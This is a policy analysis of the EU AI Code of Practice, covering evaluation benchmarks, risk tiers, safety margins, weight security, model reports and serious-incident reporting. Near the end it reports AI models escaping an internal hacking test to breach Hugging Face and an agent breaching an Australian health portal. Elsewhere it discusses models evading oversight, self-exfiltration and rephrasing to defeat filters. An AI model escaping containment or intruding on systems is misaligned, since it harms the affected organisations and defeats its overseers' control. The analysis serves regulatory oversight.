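- use their findings to threaten anyone.

They must also follow the signatory's published procedure for reporting vulnerabilities. This procedure lets the signatory delay publication for up to 30 business days after learning of the findings, or longer if exceptionally necessary.

The protection seems to cover only researchers whom the signatory has accepted. An academic who follows the same ethical standards but finds a serious flaw through an ordinary paid account has no clear promise of protection. Extending the promise to anyone who follows the same rules would fit the measure's purpose and place little extra burden on signatories.

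### How much existing benchmarks cover

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani et al., 2025) compared six benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists as sources of systemic risk. Its 194,955 questions came from five benchmarks in common use among large developers and from the newer Humanity's Last Exam. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that agreed with them best, labelled the rest. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect.

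| Capability listed in the Code | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive cyber | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 17 |
| Reasoning about itself | 11 |
| Operating autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Replicating, improving or modifying itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

The three capabilities with no relevant questions are central to the risk of losing control of a model. By contrast, Prandi and colleagues count 88% of all questions as relevant to harmful manipulation. That figure is misleading because it includes every question on false statements or bias. Most of these come from ordinary exams, and a wrong answer about chemistry, for example, shows little about whether a model could manipulate voters.

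The selection of benchmarks also exaggerates the gaps. The study leaves out coding benchmarks, confidential work by external evaluators, and specialised tests such as SecureBio, which OpenAI and Anthropic used according to the study's own survey. The results show that running the best-known benchmarks would not be enough to meet Measure 3.2, but given these omissions, they do not show that developers never test for these dangers.

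*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes cyber tests as fairly mature and tests for manipulation and loss of control as at an early stage. The exception for similarly safe models therefore has a weakness. A signatory can compare an old and a new model on cyber benchmarks with some confidence, but equal scores on loss-of-control tests are much weaker evidence that the two are similarly safe.

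### Grading models on the Code's four risks

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, September 2026) presents a public index that scores models on the Code's four specified risks. The index covers 18 models, tested on 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks. A higher score means safer behaviour.

They first gave each model the original item, but did not count the result toward the grade because the model might have seen the item in training. They then changed the wording, tone or framing, or asked the model to reconsider its answer. Finally, they placed the request in a realistic setting that gave the model a job, documents and an earlier conversation.

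On the original items, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 72. In the realistic settings, GPT-5.6 Sol rose to 88 and DeepSeek V4 Pro fell to 52, which widened the gap from 8 points to almost 37. This is good evidence that the Code is right to require external validity.

The index shows an average score and a worst-case score, which uses each model's least safe answer to each item. The worst-case score was lower for every model, with drops ranging from 15 points for Claude Sonnet 5 to 37 for the small Llama 3.1 8B. Chance explains part of this drop. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each of five versions of a question safely would answer all five safely only 59% of the time, even if the wording made no difference. But an attacker can rephrase a request as often as they like, so the worst-case score is the better guide to misuse.

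Two AI models graded the answers that needed judgement, and agreed with human graders nearly as well as the humans agreed with each other (0.78 and 0.79, against 0.82). A human reviewer checked a sample of the rewritten items and found that 83% preserved the original harm. For items on manipulation the figure was only 67%, so the manipulation scores are less reliable.

The index mainly measures whether a model goes along with harmful requests, and not how much help it could give. Users can add the model's general ability with the formula

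score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is a general capability score and w is the weight given to capability. A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 gets 80 if w is 0 and about 57 if w is 0.5. The weight makes the assumption about capability explicit, but measuring general capability is a poor substitute for testing whether a model can help with a biological weapon. Emmerson and colleagues write that the index does not measure legal compliance.

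### Is there a state of the art to require?

Companies can object that the Code requires something that does not exist yet. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues wrote in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) that no standards existed to promote the quality or legitimacy of general-purpose AI evaluations. A year later, Vanschoren still found a lack of common standards. The European Commission (2025) also presented its researchers' review of about 110 studies on the shortcomings of AI benchmarks.

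The Code's definitions strengthen the objection. "Best practice" means the methods providers accept as best, while the "state of the art" goes beyond best practice. A company that copies its most careful competitor could therefore still fall short of the state of the art, and it may find out only when the AI Office questions its tests.

Experts can recognise a bad test without agreeing on the best one. Ten attempts are too few to show that a model lacks an ability, and testing a model that refuses every question does not measure what it knows. Many companies had not reached even a basic level of testing when the Code appeared. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, cited a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks.

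In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) propose a way to decide how much testing a regulator can demand. EU law requires a measure to be suitable, necessary and balanced, and they apply each condition to tests. Several of them work at the AI Office but write in a personal capacity.

- A suitable test gives enough information about the risk. It should be realistic, sensitive enough to detect changes in performance, specific to the risk, and scientifically rigorous.
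- A test is necessary if no other test is at least as informative and less of a burden.
- It is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh what it reveals. This depends on the model's risk and the provider's size.

Three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws differ in cost and in the strength of the evidence they provide. HonestCyberEval is cheap and points the model to the code that contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but passing is only weak evidence that it could. BountyBench is closer to the work of security experts and costs more to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and gives the strongest statistical evidence, but appears to be the most expensive. A regulator could accept HonestCyberEval by default and require BountyBench or CyberGym when there are signs of higher risk.

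This approach fits the Code, which already combines light tests with fuller ones. It depends on good elicitation, because a model can fail even an easy test if testers use it poorly. Mougan and colleagues admit that researchers still lack methods for comparing how informative two tests are, or for weighing the information a test provides against its burden.

The replies therefore justify enforcing a minimum now, but not fining a company for choosing one serious method over another, because neither the company nor the AI Office could have known in advance which method counted as the state of the art.

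### Are there enough evaluators?

Suppose ten providers each release four new models a year, and a team of three spends 20 business days testing each model for each of the four specified risks. The 160 evaluations would take 9,600 person-days a year, or about 44 people working full-time.

Model evaluation doesn't require many people, but few have the right combination of skills. An evaluator of biological risk needs to understand both biology and language models, work securely, and be independent of the developers that might otherwise employ them. Demand for evaluators also comes in bursts, because competitors often release models at around the same time.

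The European Commission has been trying to increase the supply of evaluators. It set up a Network of Evaluators, and it reports that more than 70 organisations took part in a workshop in December 2024. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers see EU Commission build ‘network of evaluators’* that the network might produce a shortlist of qualified reviewers for companies and the Commission to hire. In a call for participants in a later workshop, the Commission said the AI Office was still working with outside experts on the requirements for evaluators' independence and qualifications.

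The AI Office can also do some testing itself. It was one of three members of an international network of public AI safety institutes to run cyber tests on AI agents in a joint exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 experts, whose tasks include advising on assessment methods.

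The shortage of qualified external evaluators justifies an exception for companies that search and find nobody, but such an exception is easy to abuse. A developer could offer evaluators one week and very limited access, receive no applications, and report that its search had failed. The AI Office should reject that argument, because Appendix 3.5 entitles external evaluators to adequate access and time, and the developer offered neither. A public list of qualified evaluators would make such claims easier to check, since the AI Office could ask those listed whether the company had contacted them.

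## Deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and the safeguards required

Once a signatory has its test results, it must decide whether the model is safe enough to develop further, release or use. Neither Article 55(1)(b) nor the Code sets a level above which a systemic risk is unacceptable. Each signatory writes its own criteria, justifies them to the AI Office, and may proceed only if the model meets them.

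### The Framework

The criteria belong in the Safety and Security Framework, a standing document that covers all of a signatory's models with systemic risk. Commitment 1 requires the Framework to be "state-of-the-art". Besides a general description of the company's processes, Measure 1.1 requires it to contain:

- the points in a model's life at which the company will run lighter tests, and the reasons for choosing them;
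- the criteria for accepting a risk, including the systemic risk tiers, with a justification;
- the safeguards the company would need at each tier;
- forecasts of when the company will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached;
- whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to proceed, and how;
- who is responsible for managing the risks, and how the company updates the Framework.

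The forecasts are meant to show how much time remains to prepare safeguards. They can be ranges or probability distributions, and the company must state the assumptions behind them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that tests advanced models, has blanks for early, middle and late estimates (the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles).

Suppose a company's best model can complete hacking tasks that take an expert 8 hours, and the next tier starts at 40 hours. Reaching it requires a fivefold increase in task length, or about 2.3 doublings. If task length doubles every six months, the company will reach the tier in about 14 months. If it doubles every four months, that falls to about nine. A company that needs a year to strengthen its security would be ready in time only at the slower rate.

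Signatories are still working out how to make these forecasts. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, the Commission's taskforce of signatories has discussed combining companies' estimates into an industry-wide forecast. This would make it easier to spot a company whose forecast is unusually optimistic about risk.

A signatory must finish approving its Framework internally within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model has systemic risk, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The Office may therefore receive a company's first Framework only a week before release, and the company does not have to wait for the Office's approval.

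After the release, the signatory must review the Framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the Framework is no longer adequate, for example after a near miss involving a similar model. The review covers whether the Framework suits the models the signatory expects to have over the next year, and whether the signatory has followed it. The signatory must record each departure from the Framework and the reasons for it. Every update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why.

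### From a scenario to an estimate of risk

For each systemic risk, a signatory first gathers information that is not specific to the model, such as past incident records, expert interviews and analyses of what competing models can do (Measure 3.1). It then builds on its risk scenarios to work out how the harm could happen (Measure 3.3). Measure 3.4 requires it to estimate how probable and severe the harm is.

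For example, criminal gangs might attack hospitals through a flaw in shared software. A company could break this scenario into steps and estimate each one. The numbers here are invented.

| Step | Estimate | Left after this step, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs try to use the model for such an attack | 200 a year | 200 |
| They get past the model's safeguards | 10% | 20 |
| The model finds a flaw they can exploit | 5% | 1 |
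| They complete the attack | 20% | 0.2 |

The company would expect 0.2 successful attacks a year, or one every five years. The chance of at least one attack in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. If each attack causes €50 million of damage, the expected damage is €10 million a year. To isolate the model's contribution, the company would subtract the attacks that the gangs could have carried out without it.

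Tests of safeguards help estimate the 10% in the table, and tests of the model's abilities help estimate the 5%. If a new model found a usable flaw in 25% of cases instead of 5%, the expected number of attacks would rise from 0.2 to 1 a year.

The Code doesn't require numerical risk estimates. The text by Samwald and colleagues allows a signatory to express its estimate as a probability distribution, as a position in a matrix such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or as a single word such as "moderate". A single word is the least useful because the AI Office cannot tell from it which step the signatory considered unlikely.

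### Tiers and the safety margin

Measure 4.1 requires the signatory to define measurable systemic risk tiers based on the model's capabilities. The tiers can also take account of the model's tendencies or of risk estimates, and at least one must be above the model's current level. Tiers are compulsory for the four specified risks, but for any other systemic risk, a signatory may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

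Suppose a provider measures hacking ability with 400 tasks and sets three tiers by the share of tasks the model solves.

| Tier | Score | Safeguards the provider needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% to under 40% | Monitoring for misuse |
| 2 | 40% to under 60% | Also filters, and identity checks for users who want help with hacking |
| 3 | 60% or more | Also access for vetted security firms only, and defences against state attackers |

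A new model solves 208 of the 400 tasks, or 52%. This puts it in Tier 2, and the provider has all the Tier 2 safeguards. But 400 tasks are only a sample of the tasks that attackers might set. At 95% confidence, the usual formula gives

52% ± 1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 / 400) = 52% ± 4.9 percentage points

so the true rate probably lies between 47.1% and 56.9%. Even the upper end is below Tier 3.

The Code also requires a safety margin, which must allow for improvements in the model after the test, weaknesses in the assessment, and the possibility that safeguards fail. The provider therefore adds points to the upper end of the range in case attackers use the model more skilfully than its testers did, and the number of points added determines whether the risk is judged acceptable.

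| Margin | Upper end plus margin | Tier | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 2 | Release |
| 2 points | 58.9% | 2 | Release |
| 5 points | 61.9% | 3 | Hold back until the Tier 3 safeguards are ready |

The provider cannot release the model if the margin is above 3.1 points. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", but it mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments. If outside testers raised the score of the provider's last model by 5 points after release, the provider would struggle to justify a margin of 2 points.

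A larger test could reverse the decision again. If the model solved 52% of 1,600 tasks, the uncertainty would shrink to 2.4 points, and adding this and a 5-point margin would bring the total to 59.4%. The provider could then release the model with its existing safeguards. This gives providers a good reason to test thoroughly, because greater uncertainty pushes the total closer to the next tier.

In practice, companies have found margins hard to establish. An early version of Anthropic's safety policy required a buffer for a sixfold increase in scale between the tested model and the danger level (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 the company reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer. It had relied on observation and rough predictions because its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence.

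Under Measure 4.2, the signatory may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment from the start. It must also act if it can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. The measure covers development and use as well as release, so it also applies to models that only the company's own researchers use.

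The signatory must also judge the overall risk, because several risks that are acceptable separately may be too large together. If each of four independent risks has a 5% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. As METR notes, the Code does not prescribe how to decide whether the total is acceptable.

### Models similar to a safe one

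Appendix 2 exempts models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model from external testing. The exemption applies separately to each risk, so a new version trained on much more program code could qualify for biological risk but not for cyber offence.

For a risk that qualifies, the signatory must still identify the risk, decide whether it is acceptable and explain to the AI Office how its model compares with the reference model. If the reference model turns out not to be safe, the signatory has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped.

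Small gains in capability can add up under this exemption, because the appendix does not clearly prevent providers from using a model that qualified despite a minor gain as the next reference. The provider in the example, starting from 52%, would reach Tier 3 after eight updates that each added one point, and none of those updates would look significant. The AI Office should insist that providers compare each update with the last model that went through full external testing.

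### Safety mitigations

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that suit how the company releases the model and withstand deliberate attacks. Its examples, none of which is compulsory, include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and giving access to vetted users first. They also include more experimental techniques, such as mathematical guarantees about the model's behaviour.

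Safeguards work best in combination. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests, and each attempt is independent. An attacker who rephrases a request 100 times has a 99% chance of getting at least one answer, so the filter alone is almost useless against a patient attacker. If the company closes an account after three blocked requests, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. But an attacker with ten accounts has a chance of about 79%, so companies also need to check who is opening accounts.

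Anthropic published a similar plan in October 2024, with access controls, real-time filters, slower monitoring of past conversations, and a procedure for quickly fixing any weakness that attackers find.

### Security

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without filters or monitoring. Commitment 6 therefore requires signatories to protect the weights until they publish or securely delete them. Each signatory must define a Security Goal that specifies which attackers its defences are meant to stop.

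The security goal must cover attacks by outside groups without state backing. The Code's glossary describes these groups as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. They already have major attack infrastructure but no access to the company. This description is much more precise than the "adequate level" of protection in Article 55(1)(d), and a security team can plan for it.

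The goal must also cover insiders, who include senior researchers, industrial spies on the staff, and AI models that might copy themselves outside the company or sabotage its work. The Code does not expressly mention states, but a signatory must cover "other expected threat actors" in light of what its models can do. The developer of a model with great military value could therefore hardly leave out foreign intelligence services, though the Code does not specify when such services count as expected.

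Appendix 4 lists the defences.

| Area | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| General security | Keep intruders off the network | Multi-factor login, prompt software updates |
| Stored weights | Track every copy and prevent new ones | Register of devices, encryption of at least 256-bit strength |
| Access to weights | Limit which people and programs can reach them | Checks of permissions every six months, limits on the rate of output |
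| Insiders | Prevent theft and sabotage from within | Background checks, isolated environments for running models |
| Assurance | Find out whether the defences work | Mock attacks, outside reviews, a team that responds to alarms |

Limiting the rate of output is a simple example of these defences. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the system lets out no more than 10 gigabytes a day, a thief needs at least 100 days to copy the model, which gives the security team time to notice. A signatory can replace a listed defence with another that achieves the same purpose, and can add defences in stages as the model becomes more capable.

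A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than one they could download for free. But the Code doesn't specify which capabilities count. A model that is weaker overall than the best open model could still be better at designing viruses. The exemption should apply only if the model is weaker in every capability relevant to a systemic risk. The chapter's rule that signatories interpret it in light of its purpose supports this reading.

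### Releasing the weights

Open release of a model's weights is the hardest case for Measure 4.2, because the provider cannot recall downloaded copies. The Code neither prohibits open release nor sets a special safety margin for it.

Suppose the provider in the cyber example wants to publish its model's weights. The Tier 2 safeguards are filters and identity checks, and neither works on a copy that runs on someone else's computer. The provider's margin also has to cover everything outsiders might learn to do with the model over the following years. If the provider sets the margin at 10 points, the upper end becomes 66.9%, well inside Tier 3. By its own criteria, the provider could offer the model as an online service with a 2-point margin but could not publish the weights.

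METR's template leads to a similar result. A developer that followed it would not publish the weights of a model that could substantially help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons. By default, the developer would also decide against open release of a model that could carry out hacking tasks that would take an expert 40 hours.

Defenders of open models have two good replies. First, some safeguards still work after someone downloads the model. If the developer removes dangerous biology from the training data, the model never learns it, and an attacker would have to teach it. Second, a new open model adds little risk if an equally capable one is already available. Measure 3.1 allows for this argument, since it includes analyses of other models on the market.

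However, the argument about existing models cannot justify the first open release above a given tier. That release matters most because later developers can all cite it to justify their own. One of the examples in Measure 5.1 is a cautious compromise in which the company first offers the model as a service and withholds the weights until it has seen how people use it.

### What companies have published

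Developers wrote frameworks of this kind before the Code required them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the Code with frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks predate the Code.

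OpenAI (2026) published a document on 28 May that serves as the public summary of its Framework under the Code. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, is voluntary, and the company addresses legal requirements that go beyond it in separate documents, such as its compliance framework for California. The policy is still relevant here because Anthropic says the Frameworks that the Code requires build on it.

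| | OpenAI | Anthropic | METR's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Three tiers, from little extra help to novel threats | Two thresholds, for known and for novel weapons | One tier, with a note on adding a second |
| Automation of AI research | Part of three tiers for loss of control, which compare the model with human experts | The model could replace all research staff at competitive cost, or progress doubles because of AI | Half of all 40-hour research projects completed, or research more than twice as fast |
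| How the company decides whether a model has reached a tier | Preset test levels, which the summary does not give, and overall judgement | Analysis and argument, without detailed tests set in advance | Mostly task length and comparison with earlier models |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a test result as the least a model can do, and the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. Both practices are strengths because they add a safety margin. For harmful manipulation, however, the framework has no tiers, and OpenAI does not yet estimate the probability and severity of the harm. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand.

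The Code does not allow this exception, though OpenAI may be right about monitoring. Manipulation is one of the four specified risks, for which tiers are compulsory. METR also left its tier for manipulation blank, which suggests that one is hard to define. A provisional tier, based for example on a measured change in people's opinions in a controlled study, would still be better than none.

The summary also does not forecast when OpenAI will reach its next tiers or link particular safeguards to each tier. The Code allows signatories to shorten the public version, so the AI Office may have received both. OpenAI currently lists only the four specified risks, leaving out discrimination and other everyday harms, as Hacker and colleagues feared.

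Anthropic's policy conflicts with the Code on a more basic point. The company used to promise to reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with plans it expects to carry out whatever other companies do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry that it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

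This argument is reasonable in general, but Measure 4.2 does not allow a signatory to release a model with unacceptable risks on the grounds that a competitor might release a worse one. Article 55 of the Act also partly addresses the concern about competitors, because it applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk on the EU market. Anthropic therefore needs a stricter rule in its Framework for the Code than in its voluntary policy.

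Anthropic's security standard may also be too narrow. The company now promises to maintain or improve on its ASL-3 standard, but in May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that standard must protect against. The Code's definition of insiders includes senior members of the research team, so ASL-3 alone would probably not satisfy Measure 6.1.

### Can a company always pass its own test?

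Critics can object that companies themselves decide in advance what risk is acceptable, a point made in AI Frontiers' otherwise favourable *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). If the provider in the cyber example disliked its result, it could start Tier 3 at 70% instead of 60%, and the same model would pass with the same 5-point margin. Measure 4.1 requires a tier above the model's level, but a company can always add a higher one.

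A provider only has to finalize its Framework two weeks before release. By then it probably already knows the model's test results, and a limit it sets after seeing them does not restrain it much.

The Code does make such a move harder to hide. The provider has to justify why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and its own estimates may contradict that justification. If its risk model for hospital attacks shows damage rising sharply once an AI model solves 60% of the tasks, a tier that starts at 70% is too high. The provider must also explain any change in the changelog. Because a Framework must be state-of-the-art, the AI Office can ask why one company tolerates a risk that its competitors do not.

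A provider's finding that a risk is acceptable does not bind the Commission. Article 55 still requires the provider to mitigate systemic risks, and the Commission can use its enforcement powers whatever risk tier the provider has assigned.

These replies are convincing against a crude change from 60% to 70%, but weaker when the tiers are defined in words. For example, OpenAI's second cyber tier depends on whether a model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", and honest experts could disagree about that. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automated AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and it published a report on sabotage risk as an additional precaution.

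Thresholds also change for good reasons. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 to match the threat more closely. Between August and November 2025, METR raised the tier for AI research in its template from 8-hour to 40-hour projects, but also raised the security level the tier requires. Outsiders often won't be able to tell whether a company made such a change because it learned something or because its next model was about to cross the threshold.

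Signatories should fix their tiers before the final round of testing and apply any more lenient tier only to the next model. This rule would remove most of the suspicion and place little burden on an honest company, which already has to forecast when it will reach the next tier.

### Would a fixed numerical limit be better?

Some researchers would go further and set the acceptable level of risk as a number. METR cites *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which gives the example of tolerating at most a 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The hospital scenario, with its 18% chance, would exceed that limit. If the company improved its safeguards so that 5% of gangs got past them instead of 10%, the expected number of attacks would halve to 0.1 a year. The chance of at least one attack would fall to 9.5%, which is within the limit.

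Under a limit like this, a company can choose its tests and safeguards, but not how much risk other people must accept. Other industries already have such limits. Under EU certification guidance for large aircraft, a failure that would destroy the plane is acceptable only if engineers expect it no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

Aircraft engineers, however, have decades of data on how often parts fail, while estimates for AI are far less certain. In the hospital scenario, suppose experts agree only that the chance of finding a usable flaw is between 1% and 25%. The yearly chance of an attack then ranges from 4% to 63%. A company that wanted to meet a fixed limit could choose an estimate near the bottom of the range, so people would argue about the estimates instead of the limit.

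Researchers are trying to narrow that range. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* uses experts' judgements to connect test scores with the probability of harm, and *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* describes severe outcomes that developers should avoid. METR, which includes both papers in its reading list, warns that there is no clear mapping from benchmark scores to real-world harm.

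It is therefore too early to set a binding numerical limit, but the first review of the Code could require signatories to estimate each of the four specified risks as a range, step by step, and compare it with a common reference level. A company whose range extended above that level could still release its model if it explained why. The AI Office could then compare companies' estimates for each step and ask about large differences. For example, one company might believe that 1% of attackers would get past its safeguards, while another with similar safeguards believed that 20% would.

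## Reports, serious incidents and responsibility inside the company

Commitment 7 requires signatories to write a Safety and Security Model Report for each model with systemic risk, explaining their decision to release the model. They must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. They may redact only what national security law requires them to redact.

### The case for release

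Under Measure 7.2, the signatory must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, state the safety margin it used, and describe how it reached its decision. It must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For the provider whose model solved 52% of its hacking tasks, with the next tier at 60%, these conditions might include an outside team getting the model to solve more than 60% of the tasks, or criminals regularly getting past the identity checks.

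These conditions are probably the most useful part of the report for a regulator, because the AI Office can watch for them itself. If one occurs, the signatory must update the report. But the signatory chooses their wording, and a condition such as "significant new evidence of misuse" would be hard to enforce.

The rest of the Model Report contains the evidence, including:

- how the company built the model, how people are expected to use it, and the principles and system prompt (standing instructions) it is meant to follow;
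- all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with the methods of testing, scoring and elicitation;
- the safeguards and their limitations;
- available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers, or the reasons why no external evaluator tested the model;
- the techniques the company intends to use to develop the model over the next six months;
- developments that change the wider risks, such as a more efficient training method.

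For each relevant evaluation, the signatory must include at least five random samples of the testers' inputs and the model's outputs. The samples let the AI Office check whether a score measures what the company believes it measures. If a fault in the testing software ended 20% of the attempts early and lowered the score, five random samples would have about a 67% chance of including at least one of those attempts. If the fault affected only 5% of attempts, the chance would fall to 23%, and the AI Office would need 59 samples to raise it to 95%. The Office can request more samples, and it should do so for any test that the release decision depends on.

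A signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. If the cause is the company's own change to the model, such as giving it new tools, the company must finish the update before releasing the change. For its most capable models, the company must also send an update at least every six months. This does not apply if the model has not changed, if the company will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model is similarly safe to a reference model.

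The signatory may deliver the Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith. The signatory must then immediately send an interim report with the justification for release and any changes in the wider risks, but this doesn't have to include the evaluation results. For a model released on Monday 5 October 2026, the AI Office might not see these results until 26 October, after three weeks of public use. The company must still complete the risk assessment before release.

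### What the public sees

Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

| Information | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for release and safety margin | In the Model Report | At most a summary |
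| Evaluation results | In full, with samples | High-level description of the risk assessment |
| Safeguards | In the Model Report, with further detail on request | High-level description |
| External evaluators' reports | With the Model Report, if available | If the evaluator publishes them |
| Development plans for the next six months | In the Model Report | No duty to publish |
| Detailed architecture and records of key decisions | On request | No duty to publish |
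| Serious incident reports | Yes | No duty to publish |

Signatories do not have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a similarly safe model. For other models, the signatory itself judges whether publication is "necessary". This makes the measure weak, because outside researchers cannot easily argue that a summary is necessary when they do not know what the full report contains. Measure 10.2 could always require a plain statement of which risk tier a model has reached. The good reasons for keeping some material confidential, such as a description of how testers got past a filter, do not apply to that statement.

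### Reporting a serious incident

Commitment 9 specifies how signatories report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The text by Samwald and colleagues lists nine items of information:

1. when the incident started and ended;
2. the harm and the people it affected;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. the model involved;
5. the available material on the model's role;
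6. what the signatory has done or intends to do in response;
7. what it recommends that the authorities do;
8. a root cause analysis, including the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed;
9. related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses.

The first report must contain items 1 to 7, as far as the signatory knows them. The deadline depends on the harm.

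| What the model's involvement led to | First report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | Within 5 days |
| A person's death | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | Within 15 days |

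The period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

For example, if a company learns on 1 March that its model helped criminals break into a bank, the first report is due by 6 March and the first update by 3 April. If the company resolves the incident on 10 May, it has until 9 July to send the final report. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The Code sets no deadline for resolving an incident, so an investigation could continue for years as long as the company keeps sending updates.

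Signatories must also look for incidents in sources such as police reports, the media and research papers, and tell users and downstream companies how to report them. They must keep the records for at least five years. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing under either the Code or the template that the Commission published in November 2025. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, describes the template.

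### Serious incidents and near misses

Under Article 3(49) of the Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the harms in the table above except a cybersecurity breach. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the terms in this definition vague or undefined. The European Commission's draft guidance on these terms is for high-risk systems under Article 73, so it helps model providers only by analogy.

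The five-day deadline for breaches therefore does not quite match the Act's definition. The Code's glossary gives precedence to the Act's definitions, which could mean that signatories have to report a breach only if it also causes one of the harms listed there. But a separate deadline for breaches would then have little purpose. A signatory that reads the Code in good faith should report any serious breach, although the Commission could fine it for not reporting only if the breach also meets the Act's definition.

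A near miss is when a serious incident could have happened but did not. Suppose a model escapes its test environment and reaches the internet, and an engineer shuts it down before it enters anyone else's system. The company would not have to send an incident report for this near miss. It might have to update the Model Report or review the Framework, so the AI Office could still hear of the event, but within "a reasonable amount of time" instead of days.

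The distinction matters because near misses are far more common than disasters and often have the same causes. It also gives companies an incentive to call a doubtful case a near miss.

### Two intrusions in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test of their hacking abilities and broke into some of the systems at Hugging Face, a platform for open models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the intrusion involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

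A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Type of harm | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
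|---|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to health | None known | None known |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Unlikely, as Hugging Face contained the attack | Unlikely, as the direct effects were minor |
| Infringement of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | Possible, if the models reached personal data protected by EU law | Unlikely, since Australian law mainly governs the data |
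| Serious harm to property or the environment | Possible, if damage to computer systems counts | Doubtful |
| Serious cybersecurity breach (Code only) | Yes | Probably, given the sensitivity of health data |

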